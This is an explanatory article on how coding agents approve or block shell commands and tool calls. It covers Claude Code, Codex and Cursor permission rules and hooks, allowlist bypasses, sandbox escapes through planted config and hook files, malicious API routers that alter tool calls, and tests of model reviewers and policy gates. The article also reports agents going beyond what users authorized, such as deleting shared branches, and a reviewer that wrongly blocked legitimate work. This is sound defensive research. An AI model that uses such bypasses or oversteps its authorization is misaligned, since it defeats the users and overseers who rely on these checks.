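A developer could write a rule against any program that reads a file and then sends a request. It would flag the theft, but also backup scripts and tools that upload reports. Theft is far rarer than careless code, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem. If one snippet in 10,000 were a theft and the rule flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms for each real one.

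Bhatt and colleagues make the same point about programs that encrypt a person's home directory, which the owner may run for privacy or a criminal may run to demand a ransom. They conclude that "code alone is not inherently malicious or benign", and for that part of their benchmark they test models' responses to openly malicious requests instead of scanning the code.

In LlamaFirewall, Meta accordingly uses CodeShield to catch accidental flaws. It relies on a model reviewer, which compares the agent's behavior with the user's goal, to catch an agent that a web page has tricked into sending out a user's data. Meta also lists CodeShield among its defenses against malicious code that arrives through prompt injection. CodeShield can help if the attacker plants a recognizable flaw to exploit later, but it would miss a script that only uploads a file, because that script contains no such flaw.

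Fixed rules prevent harm better when the developer knows what the job requires. A rule for the salary averages can forbid every connection. The payroll upload needs a connection, so its rule would have to name the one address that the worker approved.

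## Cursor, Codex and Claude Code: approving shell commands before they run

Coding agents on a developer's own computer constantly need approval decisions, because a single shell command can start any program on the machine. For each command, the agent's software runs it immediately, refuses it, or waits for the developer's approval.

### Run, ask or refuse

Claude Code decides with three lists of rules. It checks the deny list first, then the ask list, then the allow list, according to a guide from the University of Vermont. A broad permission therefore can't override a specific ban. Suppose the office worker's project has these settings:

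```json
{"permissions": {
  "deny":  ["Read(./salaries.csv)"],
  "ask":   ["Bash(git push *)"],
  "allow": ["Bash(python average.py)"]
}}
```

Claude can run the script without asking, has to ask before publishing code with Git, and can't open the salary file with its file-reading tool. But with the sandbox off, `average.py` can still open the file, because Claude Code applies the rule to its own tools and the script is a separate program. The sandbox limits the script but not the file-reading tool.

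When no rule applies, Anthropic's defaults let Claude read files freely but require approval for edits and for shell commands, except a fixed set of read-only commands such as `ls`, `grep` and some forms of `git`. If the developer chooses "don't ask again", approval for edits lasts until the session ends, but approval for a shell command is permanent in that project. A developer who makes that choice for `python average.py` therefore also approves running any later version of the file.

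In Codex, the sandbox mode determines what a command can do, and a separate approval policy determines when Codex has to ask for approval. The usual preset lets commands run freely inside the project folder but requires approval to write elsewhere or use the network. A stricter policy called "untrusted" ran only commands that Codex recognized as safe reads, but OpenAI has retired it, as reported in Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026).

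| Step in the salary job | Claude Code, sandbox off, no rules | Codex, usual preset |
|---|---|---|
| Read `salaries.csv` | Runs | Runs |
| `pip install pandas` | Asks | Asks, because it needs the network |
| Write `average.py` | Asks | Runs |
| `python average.py` | Asks | Runs, without network access |

### The hook before the call

Developers who need a check that the built-in rules can't express can write a blocking hook, a program that the agent's software runs before a tool call. The call doesn't run until the hook returns a result. In Claude Code, this hook is called `PreToolUse`. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a similar hook for shell commands called `beforeShellExecution`.

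A Claude Code hook receives a description of the call as JSON. With the fields that a guide from the software company Morph lists, the last step of the salary job would look like this:

```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "transcript_path": "/home/worker/.claude/transcript.jsonl",
  "cwd": "/home/worker/reports",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Bash",
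  "tool_input": {"command": "python average.py"}
}
```

Claude Code compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, then checks an optional condition on the command. If both match, it runs the hook, which can return the decision `deny`. Otherwise it skips the hook and the call continues.

Because `cwd` gives the folder, a hook could open `average.py` and scan it just before it runs.

Anthropic's sample hook denies any command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. It would not block `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing, or a Python script that deletes files. The sample also keeps the hook's script in the project folder, where an agent can often write, so the script needs protection too.

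The developer must also decide what happens when a hook fails. Uchibeke's policy engine blocks the call if the service that makes the decision is unavailable. An outage therefore stops the agent's work, but developers can set the engine to allow calls instead while they are testing. A decision normally takes 53 milliseconds, so the delay is rarely a reason to skip the check.

### Tools that the agent was not offered

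Before any of these rules apply, the software should confirm that the requested tool exists and that the model was allowed to request it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Takedown* that this check was sometimes missing. They examined eight widely used coding agents and reported 15 security problems, withholding the agents' names while vendors worked on fixes. In five of the agents they could run any command without the user's approval, and in four they could take files from anywhere on the computer.

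A model writes a tool call as specially marked text, which the provider's API turns into a structured request. Lee and colleagues found that Anthropic's API, unlike those for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok, did not check the tool's name against the list of tools the application had sent. An injected instruction could therefore lead Claude to request a tool that the application had not offered.

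Such a request does harm only if the application still contains the tool and runs whatever it receives. Two of the eight agents ran tools that the user had disabled. One of them extracted tool calls from the model's text, so no provider checked them, and it wrote a file even in read-only mode.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has since added the check to its API. The application should check anyway, because only the application knows that a user has just switched to read-only mode. A safe order is:

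1. Confirm that the tool's name is on the list sent with this request. Refuse an unknown name instead of guessing at the nearest match.
2. Confirm that the current mode permits the tool.
3. Check that the arguments have the expected names and types.
4. Apply the approval rules and any hooks.

The fourth step can also fail if the wrong party decides whether to ask the user for approval. One agent let the model mark each call as needing approval or not, so an injected instruction could make the model mark a call as not needing it. Another agent left the decision to each extension's developer. Lee and colleagues found that seven of the ten most-installed extensions offering tools to that agent never asked.

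### Why a list of safe commands is fragile

A shell interprets a command line before it runs anything. Some characters join several commands, insert one command's output into another, or send output to a file. A checker that looks only at the first word misses any other commands and file writes on the line.

Lee and colleagues tested eight agents and could get an extra command past five of them by inserting a line break. Two of those five did not examine command lines at all. Another mistake was to approve any line that contained a permitted command's name, even in a comment that the shell ignores. Two agents avoided these errors by asking the user to approve every line with special characters. This rule is sound but produces many prompts, including one for the salary job's second call.

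Parsing the command line correctly isn't enough, because one program can start another. One agent's default allowlist included `find`, which can run a program on every file it finds, and `cargo`, which can run code from the project it builds. Wrapping one command inside another can also bypass denylists. According to Backslash Security, Codex versions before 0.129.0 did not apply a rule about `git push` on Windows when the command was wrapped in a call to the PowerShell shell.

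Options can also change what a program does. OSV's *CVE-2025-54558* (2025) records that Codex automatically approved ripgrep, a text-search program, even with options that could make it run something else. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.9.0. A shell expands a file pattern such as `*.csv` into a list of file names before it runs a command, and a program could mistake an oddly named file for an option. According to Arantic Docs, an unofficial copy of Claude Code's documentation, Claude Code therefore allows such patterns without a prompt only for commands whose options are all read-only.

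OpenAI's staff use rules that match the first few words of a command, which is more precise than naming a program. OpenAI (2026) published an example rule that lets `kubectl get` run without approval and outside the sandbox. This command displays information about programs running on a company's servers. It changes nothing, but it can display stored passwords if the user's account has access to them. An attacker using prompt injection may need only the text that a command prints, so even a read-only command can be a risk.

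### The Codex allowlist flaw

Codex once treated several Git commands as safe regardless of their options, so it ran them without asking for approval and outside the sandbox. One of these commands normally displays information about past changes, but an option makes it write to a file instead. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) showed that an attacker could use this option, through an injected instruction, to write to Git's configuration, which can name other programs for Git to run. Git then started the attacker's program the next time the developer used an ordinary Git command.

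Fogel, a researcher at the security company Pillar Security, reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 on February 4. Its severity was rated 8.6 out of 10. Since the fix, Git commands that can write or delete data no longer skip approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, these include commands with options that redirect output or override the configuration.

The platform that first handled the report could not reproduce the attack, because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth. He is right that the software has to be safe when the model complies, although frequent refusals make an attack on any one developer less likely to succeed.

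He considers three fixes. Codex could reject dangerous options, but someone would have to examine every option Git has. It could ask for approval before every Git command, which would mean more prompts. Or it could disable the relevant configuration whenever it runs Git, which would stop this attack but not the unwanted write. He argues that whether a command is safe depends on how it is invoked.

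A better fix is to keep every automatically approved command inside the sandbox. The allowlist would then determine only whether the developer is interrupted, and a mistake in it would not remove the limits on files. Codex's sandbox makes the project's Git folder read-only, so it would have blocked the write. This still relies on the sandbox's settings, which failed in an earlier case because Codex used a working folder chosen by the model to set where the model could write.

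Git commands continued to cause problems after the fix. In April 2026, OpenAI stopped Codex from automatically approving another form of Git command. In September, the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described another flaw in how Codex handled arguments to Git. The flaw, which OpenAI has also fixed, could let an attacker's code run if a developer opened a malicious folder. Approving only a short list of exact commands, with no extra options, would avoid many such errors, but even a command with no options can start another program if a configuration file names one.

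### Files that run later

In the Codex attack, the agent only wrote a file. The harmful program ran afterward, when the developer used Git, and by then Codex had finished checking. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, found the same gap in several products. The sequence is usually this:

1. The agent reads an injected instruction and writes a file in the project folder, which the sandbox permits.
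2. The agent's software checks the write, or the command that made it, and finds nothing wrong.
3. A trusted program outside the sandbox, such as the code editor, reads the file and runs what it specifies with the developer's full access.

The third step may come moments or days later. Project folders contain many files that can start programs, because developers use such files to automate testing, building and other routine work.

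| Product | What the agent could write | What ran it later | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Git's configuration | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Cursor | Hook settings | Cursor, at the end of the agent's turn | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's own copy of the Python program | The editor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git data in a folder with an unusual name | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
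| Antigravity, Google's code editor | A file of automated tasks | The editor | Google lowered the report's priority |

Before version 3.0.0, Cursor ran hooks from Claude Code settings files without asking the developer, a flaw recorded as CVE-2026-48124. A hostile repository could include such a file, or an agent could create one. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists a severity of 8.5 and says an attacker could escape the sandbox, read local data and keep running code across the agent's later turns.

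Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related problem in Claude Code, where code ran before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review someone's changes, and Claude Code ran a hook from the repository's settings before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the answer before it reads those settings.

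Google considered the Antigravity flaws valid but hard to exploit, because the developer first has to trust a repository that contains an injected instruction or fall for a trick. Developers often open strangers' repositories, so this requirement lowers the risk less than it may seem. Cohen and colleagues have a commercial interest in the problem, since they work for Pillar, which sells software that monitors this kind of handoff. However, Cursor and OpenAI accepted the reports and changed their products.

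The obvious fix is to make such files read-only. Codex protects its own settings and Git's, and if the project's `.git` entry only points to another folder, Codex protects that folder too. But a list of protected files is a denylist, which can easily be incomplete, as Cursor's flaw with the unusually named Git folder shows. Pillar Security's *The hook was already in the workspace* proposes a more general test: "will anything outside the sandbox later trust this file enough to execute it?" A vendor can apply this test more easily to its own editor than to every extension a developer might install.

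Another approach is to restrict the program that reads the file. If the editor's Python extension ran project files inside the agent's sandbox, a planted program would have only the agent's access. Some extensions would stop working there because they need wider access. The sandbox also can't restrict a service that runs outside it, even if the agent can command that service. Cohen and colleagues found that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, could all reach Docker's background service, which could do things on the computer that the sandbox blocked the agent from doing.

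Reviewing the agent's changes can miss some of them, because Git doesn't list changes to its own configuration and projects usually exclude their copy of Python as well. A cloud agent avoids part of this problem because its container disappears after the task and only the proposed changes reach the developer. Those changes can still include a harmful task file, so a reviewer should read a new configuration file as carefully as new code.

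### What people do with many prompts

When a list can't settle whether a command is safe, a tool can ask a person to approve it. Claude Code originally let Claude read files without asking but requested approval for every edit, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

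Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so even an attentive developer would approve most requests, and the 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. It would be alarming only if it were as high for harmful requests, and Anthropic did not report the rate for those. But people learn to approve without reading when they approve nearly every request.

Anthropic then added the sandbox, where commands run without a prompt, and prompts fell by 84%. A developer who had previously seen 1,000 prompts, one of them for a harmful command, would now see 160. If the sandbox removed only prompts for harmless commands, the harmful one would be 1 in 160 and easier to notice. That assumption is optimistic, because approving a command inside the sandbox may have consequences outside it, as the Cursor flaws did.

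Experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They apparently prefer to watch the agent's overall direction and step in when something goes wrong. This can work well for a developer who follows the task closely, but it works badly when a single command can do the damage. Anthropic expects it to become less effective as commands grow more complex and people run several agents at once.

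### Saving people for the decisions that matter

Lecture slides from UT Austin divide an agent's permissions into what it can access and when it must ask for approval. The access limits should provide most of the protection. If the sandbox already prevents `average.py` from using the network or changing other folders, asking the developer to approve the script adds little protection.

Some actions have to cross the boundary, and a person often has information about them that the software lacks. The office worker knows whether the company uses `payroll.example` and whether it expects the file today. A mistake may also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a salary file from a stranger's server. A short interruption is a minor problem by comparison, provided such actions are rare.

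Good candidates for mandatory approval include sending private data to a new recipient, deleting something that has no backup, paying money, changing a live service, giving someone access to an account and creating a file that another program will execute. Codex always asks for approval before a connected tool does something that the tool's own label marks as destructive. This is sensible when the label is accurate, but a tool with a false label would bypass the check, so an administrator should keep a separate list of tools that require approval.

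The person approving a request also has to be able to judge it. The office worker may struggle to work out what a long shell command does, so the prompt should describe the action in terms the worker knows, such as sending `salaries.csv` to `payroll.example`, a domain the agent has never contacted. The software should build that description from the actual request, because a description written by the model could repeat an attacker's false explanation. The approval should cover only that file and that recipient, and end once the upload is complete.

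Codex and Claude Code can also have a model answer some of these approval requests, but OpenAI warns that its reviewer model does not guarantee security and that testers have misled it.

A person can also be misled, as the employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise was. For the few actions that could do the most damage, a company can require approval from a second person who did not start the task. People can tolerate this for a handful of decisions a month, but would not for every shell command.

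## Tool calls altered by API routers: an allowlist tested against a model reviewer

Approval rules and hooks inspect a tool call on the assumption that it came from the model. This can be false when developers connect their agents to models through a third-party API router, a service that forwards each request to a model provider and returns the answer. A malicious router can alter the answer before returning it, so that the agent runs a command the model never wrote.

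### What a router can read and change

Routers are popular because one account gives access to many models, and the router can switch providers if one fails. OpenRouter, a hosted service, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers.

TLS doesn't stop an API router from tampering with tool calls, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second connection to the provider. The router can therefore read everything a decrypting proxy could, but a stranger may be running it.

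Suppose the salary job goes through a malicious router. The model returns `pip install pandas`, and the router changes the package name to that of a malicious copy. The text next to the call still describes a routine installation, and neither the model nor its provider is at fault.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 428 routers, of which 9 injected malicious tool calls and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. An honest operator can also end up running a compromised router. In March 2026, malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, appeared on PyPI and stole credentials.

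Testing a router may not reveal that it alters tool calls. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router can wait for a trigger, such as a particular tool name or number of requests, before it alters anything. A limited set of test requests may therefore get only unaltered responses.

### Four kinds of tampering

Fu and colleagues built their own router and placed it between models and four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. Of these, 277 ran a shell command, 74 created a file and 49 edited one.

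They first recorded normal runs on three bug-fixing tasks from real projects. They then replayed the model's recorded answers and altered one answer per run, so that any change in the agent's actions came from the tampering. Each condition had 1,200 runs, one for each malicious call on each task. The router altered answers in four ways:

1. It replaced the whole answer with the malicious call.
2. It kept the answer and added the malicious call at the end.
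3. It inserted the malicious call and rewrote the explanation to match.
4. It used a model to regenerate the answer around the malicious call, which left no visible join.

The agents' built-in protections stopped none of the malicious calls. Claude Code's plan mode, which is meant to be read-only, failed because only the model's instructions enforce that limit, and the injected call didn't come from the model. The agents' automatic reviewers failed because their requests also went through the router. An attack counted as successful once the call ran, so these results don't show what a sandbox could have prevented.

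A developer might not notice the attack from the agent's work, because the share of tasks that Claude Code completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points in tests with four models.

### How the allowlist and the reviewer did

Fu and colleagues then tested two added defenses on Claude Code. One, an allowlist, permitted a call only if the domain of every web address in the command and the name of every package it would install were on the list. Checking package names restricts which packages the agent can install, which allowing PyPI's domain alone would not do.

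The reviewer was a separate model that received a summary of the task, the recent tool calls and the pending call. It connected directly to its provider, so the router couldn't alter its verdict. Its first stage leaned strongly toward blocking calls, and its second stage reconsidered the blocked calls and handled exceptions.

| Check | Replaced answer | Added call | Matching explanation | Regenerated answer | Harmless calls blocked, per column |
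|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 34.9% | 44.1% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 224–292 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4% | 48.3% | 41.8% | 39.8% | 158–207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.1% | 42.4% | 41.5% | 39.1% | 74–82 |
| Kimi-2.7 Code | 49.9% | 40.3% | 42.8% | 44.4% | 416–582 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 64.0% | 51.1% | 51.8% | 50.8% | 115–159 |

Each percentage is the share of malicious calls that a check stopped, so the allowlist missed 56% to 69% of them and the reviewers missed 36% to 61%.

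Fu and colleagues report the share of blocked calls that were harmless, which was 30% to 44% for the allowlist, 9% to 14% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and up to 53% for Kimi. The allowlist thus blocked more harmless calls than three of the four reviewers while usually stopping fewer attacks. A false positive rate can't be calculated from the last column because the total number of harmless calls is missing. Fu and colleagues describe the allowlist's delay as negligible but give no separate delay or cost for the reviewers.

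The allowlist can't detect an attack that involves no domain or package, such as a file with a deliberate bug. Edits to existing files never triggered a review, so the reviewers couldn't stop the 49 malicious edits, about 12% of the set.

These rates don't predict how often either defense would stop attacks by a real router, since the researchers chose the mix of attacks and used only three tasks. The comparison also depends on which model does the reviewing. But the experiment shows that both defenses check whether a call looks acceptable, and neither can verify that the agent's model wrote it.

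A provider could solve this by signing its answers, so the agent's software could detect any change. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes that, until providers do this, the router should run in an enclave, a protected area of a processor. The developer's software checks which program is running there before it sends a request, and that program passes the data on unmodified. Developers who don't need a router can avoid the problem by connecting to the provider directly.

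### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model reviewer. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions before they run. An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies.

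The figure comes from a small test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The test used 52 real actions that employees had denied or that someone had flagged afterward. Auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The test also didn't cover attacks by a router.

Auto mode permits file reads and edits inside the project without review. Most other calls go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the tool calls but not Claude's explanations or the tool results. An explanation could lead the classifier to allow a bad call, and a tool result could contain a prompt injection. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions.

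The classifier first gives a quick yes or no. If it flags the call, it examines the call again with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can overturn a block but can't add one, so it removes false positives and creates new misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

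At a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal, if errors are independent. Auto mode therefore gives Claude the reason for each block and lets it try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Its miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, inserted into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

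A later test was less favorable to model reviewers in general. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) compared ten settings using the same procedure. The settings missed between 29% and 87% of the actions the user had not authorized. The setting that best separated authorized from unauthorized actions missed 29% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

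The same study shows that a lower miss rate can be misleading. In one comparison, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. But the reviewing model, Claude Opus 5.5, had refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks a call when it gets no verdict. Wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized actions. Having the user's request state exactly what the agent may do was a more useful improvement, as the study's title indicates.

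### How much a second check adds

Suppose a developer uses both the allowlist and the Qwen reviewer against routers that rewrite the explanation, and blocks a call if either check objects. Out of 1,200 malicious calls, the allowlist missed 827 and the reviewer missed 579. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would miss the same share of the allowlist's 827 misses as of all calls:

827 × 579 / 1,200 ≈ 399

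The pair would then stop about 67% of attacks, compared with 52% for the reviewer alone. But Fu and colleagues didn't test the two together, and the separate results are consistent with very different outcomes:

| How the checks overlap | Attacks that pass both |
|---|---|
| The allowlist stops only calls that the reviewer also stops | 579 |
| Both miss all file edits, and their other errors are independent | 426 |
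| All their errors are independent | 399 |
| They never stop the same call | 206 |

The second row is more realistic than the third. The reviewer never examined edits to existing files, and the allowlist checks domains and packages only in commands, so all 147 runs with a malicious edit would pass both. The two checks probably share other weaknesses. For example, a subtle bug in a new file contains no domain to compare with the allowlist and may look reasonable to the reviewer.

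Anthropic's August study measured how much auto mode's decisions overlapped with those of paid testers. Each of 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command, and auto mode reviewed the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 and the testers blocked 143.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, instead of the 90.5% expected with independent errors. Even the expected gain was small, and auto mode also caught most of the commands that the testers caught.

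A second model reviewer may have the same problem even if another company made it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases that both got wrong.

An attacker who targets the whole system can do even better. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested defenses for chatbots, not tool calls. Based on attacks designed for each of six layers separately, 47.3% of attacks would be expected to get past all six, but attacks on the assembled system succeeded 57.3% of the time. With a seventh layer, the system refused 83% of harmless prompts, although only 60% were refused by at least one layer when each was tested alone.

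False positives therefore add up too. If one check blocks 2% of harmless calls and another blocks 5%, the two together will normally block between 5% and 7%. A second check helps most when it uses information the first one lacks. For example, a limit on network connections still works when a reviewer has misjudged what the user wanted.

### A perfect score that blocked legitimate work

A system can stop every attack by refusing nearly everything. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (August 2026, since corrected) reports an example. Attacks on three models succeeded in 18.5% of trials with no defense and in none of 750 trials under the strictest external enforcement.

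But the strict system decided using labels that recorded where each request came from, and it refused requests before they reached the model. It also refused every harmless request from a user or a tool for a privileged (sensitive) action, such as deleting files. For example, it would have refused an office worker who wanted to delete an old copy of `salaries.csv`, just as it would have refused an attacker.

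A second experiment used a more precise rule. The software issued a token that allowed deletions in one folder, and a gate compared the path in each call with that folder. The gate stopped all 83 attempts to delete something elsewhere. In 34 of these attempts, the path used an alias that led out of the folder. A check of the path's text alone would have allowed those 34.

Legitimate deletions now succeeded in 120 of 150 trials. But injected instructions to delete something inside the permitted folder also succeeded, in 31 of 42 trials. The gate could check whether a deletion was inside that folder, but not whether the user wanted it.

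Most of the failed legitimate deletions had an unrelated cause, a limit on output length that cut off some of Claude's tool calls. Raising the limit increased the success of both legitimate deletions, to 144 of 150 trials, and injected ones, to 36 of 42.

### NOMOS: from a written policy to a rule

Companies often already have written policies about which actions need permission. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a system that turns such a document into fixed checks on tool calls:

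1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools it should govern. It does this five times, and the system keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts.
3. Ordinary code looks for rules that can't work, then repairs or rejects them.
4. The system saves the remaining rules, each with the clause it came from.

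One airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". In simplified form, the resulting rule looks like this:

```json
{"type": "forbidden",
 "tool": "update_reservation_flights",
 "condition": "cabin_is_basic_economy",
 "clause": "Basic economy flights cannot be modified"}
```

When the agent calls that tool, the gate takes the reservation number from the arguments and checks the cabin class. The gate uses only tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the user has approved something.

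The third step is essential because a fixed gate enforces rules exactly as written, including any mistakes. For a retail policy, the model turned an instruction to authenticate users first into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have continued. In a test without the third step, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

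Yu and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service and on a simulated bank under prompt injection:

| Measure | No gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline: changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail: changes that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Airline: tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail: tasks completed | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Bank: attacks that succeeded | 46.5% | 0.0% |
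| Bank: tasks completed with no attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |

Violations were measured with a separate set of handwritten rules, not the gate's own judgments. The airline agent made only 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it, but completed at least as many tasks, so its score didn't improve just because it did less. None of the differences in tasks completed in the table is statistically significant, although the airline agent became significantly more consistent over two to four attempts at the same task.

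The rule in the example also blocks some legitimate requests. The airline's policy lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, but the agent uses the same tool for upgrades and flight changes, so the gate blocks both.

The loss in harmless work varied greatly across the four sets of tasks in the injection tests, from 5 percentage points for travel to as many as 76 elsewhere. It was high where agents had to act on names or addresses they found while reading. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the gate can't distinguish that payment from one an attacker has planted.

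Despite the bank's perfect score, in 8 of 288 attacked runs an injection led the agent to send money to someone the customer had paid before. The policy permits payments to known recipients, and the benchmark didn't count these payments as successful attacks because the money didn't reach the attacker. Yu and colleagues also wrote the bank's policy themselves, whereas the airline and retail policies came with the benchmark.

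The gate takes about three microseconds per decision and makes no model calls. In the same airline test, an agent with a model reviewer completed about as many tasks, but its average run was 74% longer. A fixed gate is the better choice for rules that depend on clear facts, such as a cabin class or a known recipient, but it can't replace a reviewer when the decision depends on what the user meant.

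### What a refusal reveals

When the NOMOS gate blocks a call, it tells the agent which rule and clause applied, so the agent can find a permitted way to finish. As with STELP's feedback, an attacker who controls the agent can use these messages to look for gaps in the rules. A refusal can also reveal facts about the data the rules protect.

*Causality Laundering* describes an agent that tries to read `/etc/shadow`, a protected file of password data, and is blocked by the policy. If the error message is "permission denied" instead of "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists, and an injected instruction can make it email that fact to the attacker. A filter that searches outgoing messages for data from protected files finds nothing, because the agent never read the file.

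A more specific refusal gives an attacker more information. Suppose an injected instruction makes the office worker's agent request `severance_jones.csv`, and the refusal cites a rule about severance records. The attacker can guess that Jones is leaving the company. Repeated attempts reveal more, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. The agent can also disguise the information before sending it, for example by using a calculator tool to turn it into a number.

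The paper's proposed defense records every refusal, links it to the agent's next tool call, and blocks that call. In the test, it blocked the email about the password file. A simpler system that tracked only returned data had allowed that email.

The link is only a guess based on timing, because no one can see whether the refusal influenced the model's next decision, so the rule will block some harmless calls. Followed literally, it could stop an agent altogether after one refusal, because each blocked call is a new refusal that affects the next call. The evaluation used three scripted attacks, only one of which involved a refusal, so it doesn't show how the system would perform in ordinary work.

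A simpler precaution is to return the same message whether an item is missing or forbidden, and to record the real reason in a log that only administrators can read. The agent may waste time looking for a file it isn't allowed to open, though. Detailed explanations are safer for rules the user already knows, such as an airline's published conditions, than for rules whose wording reveals what a company is protecting. A limit on repeated refusals, like the one in auto mode, restricts how much an attacker can learn by trying one name after another.
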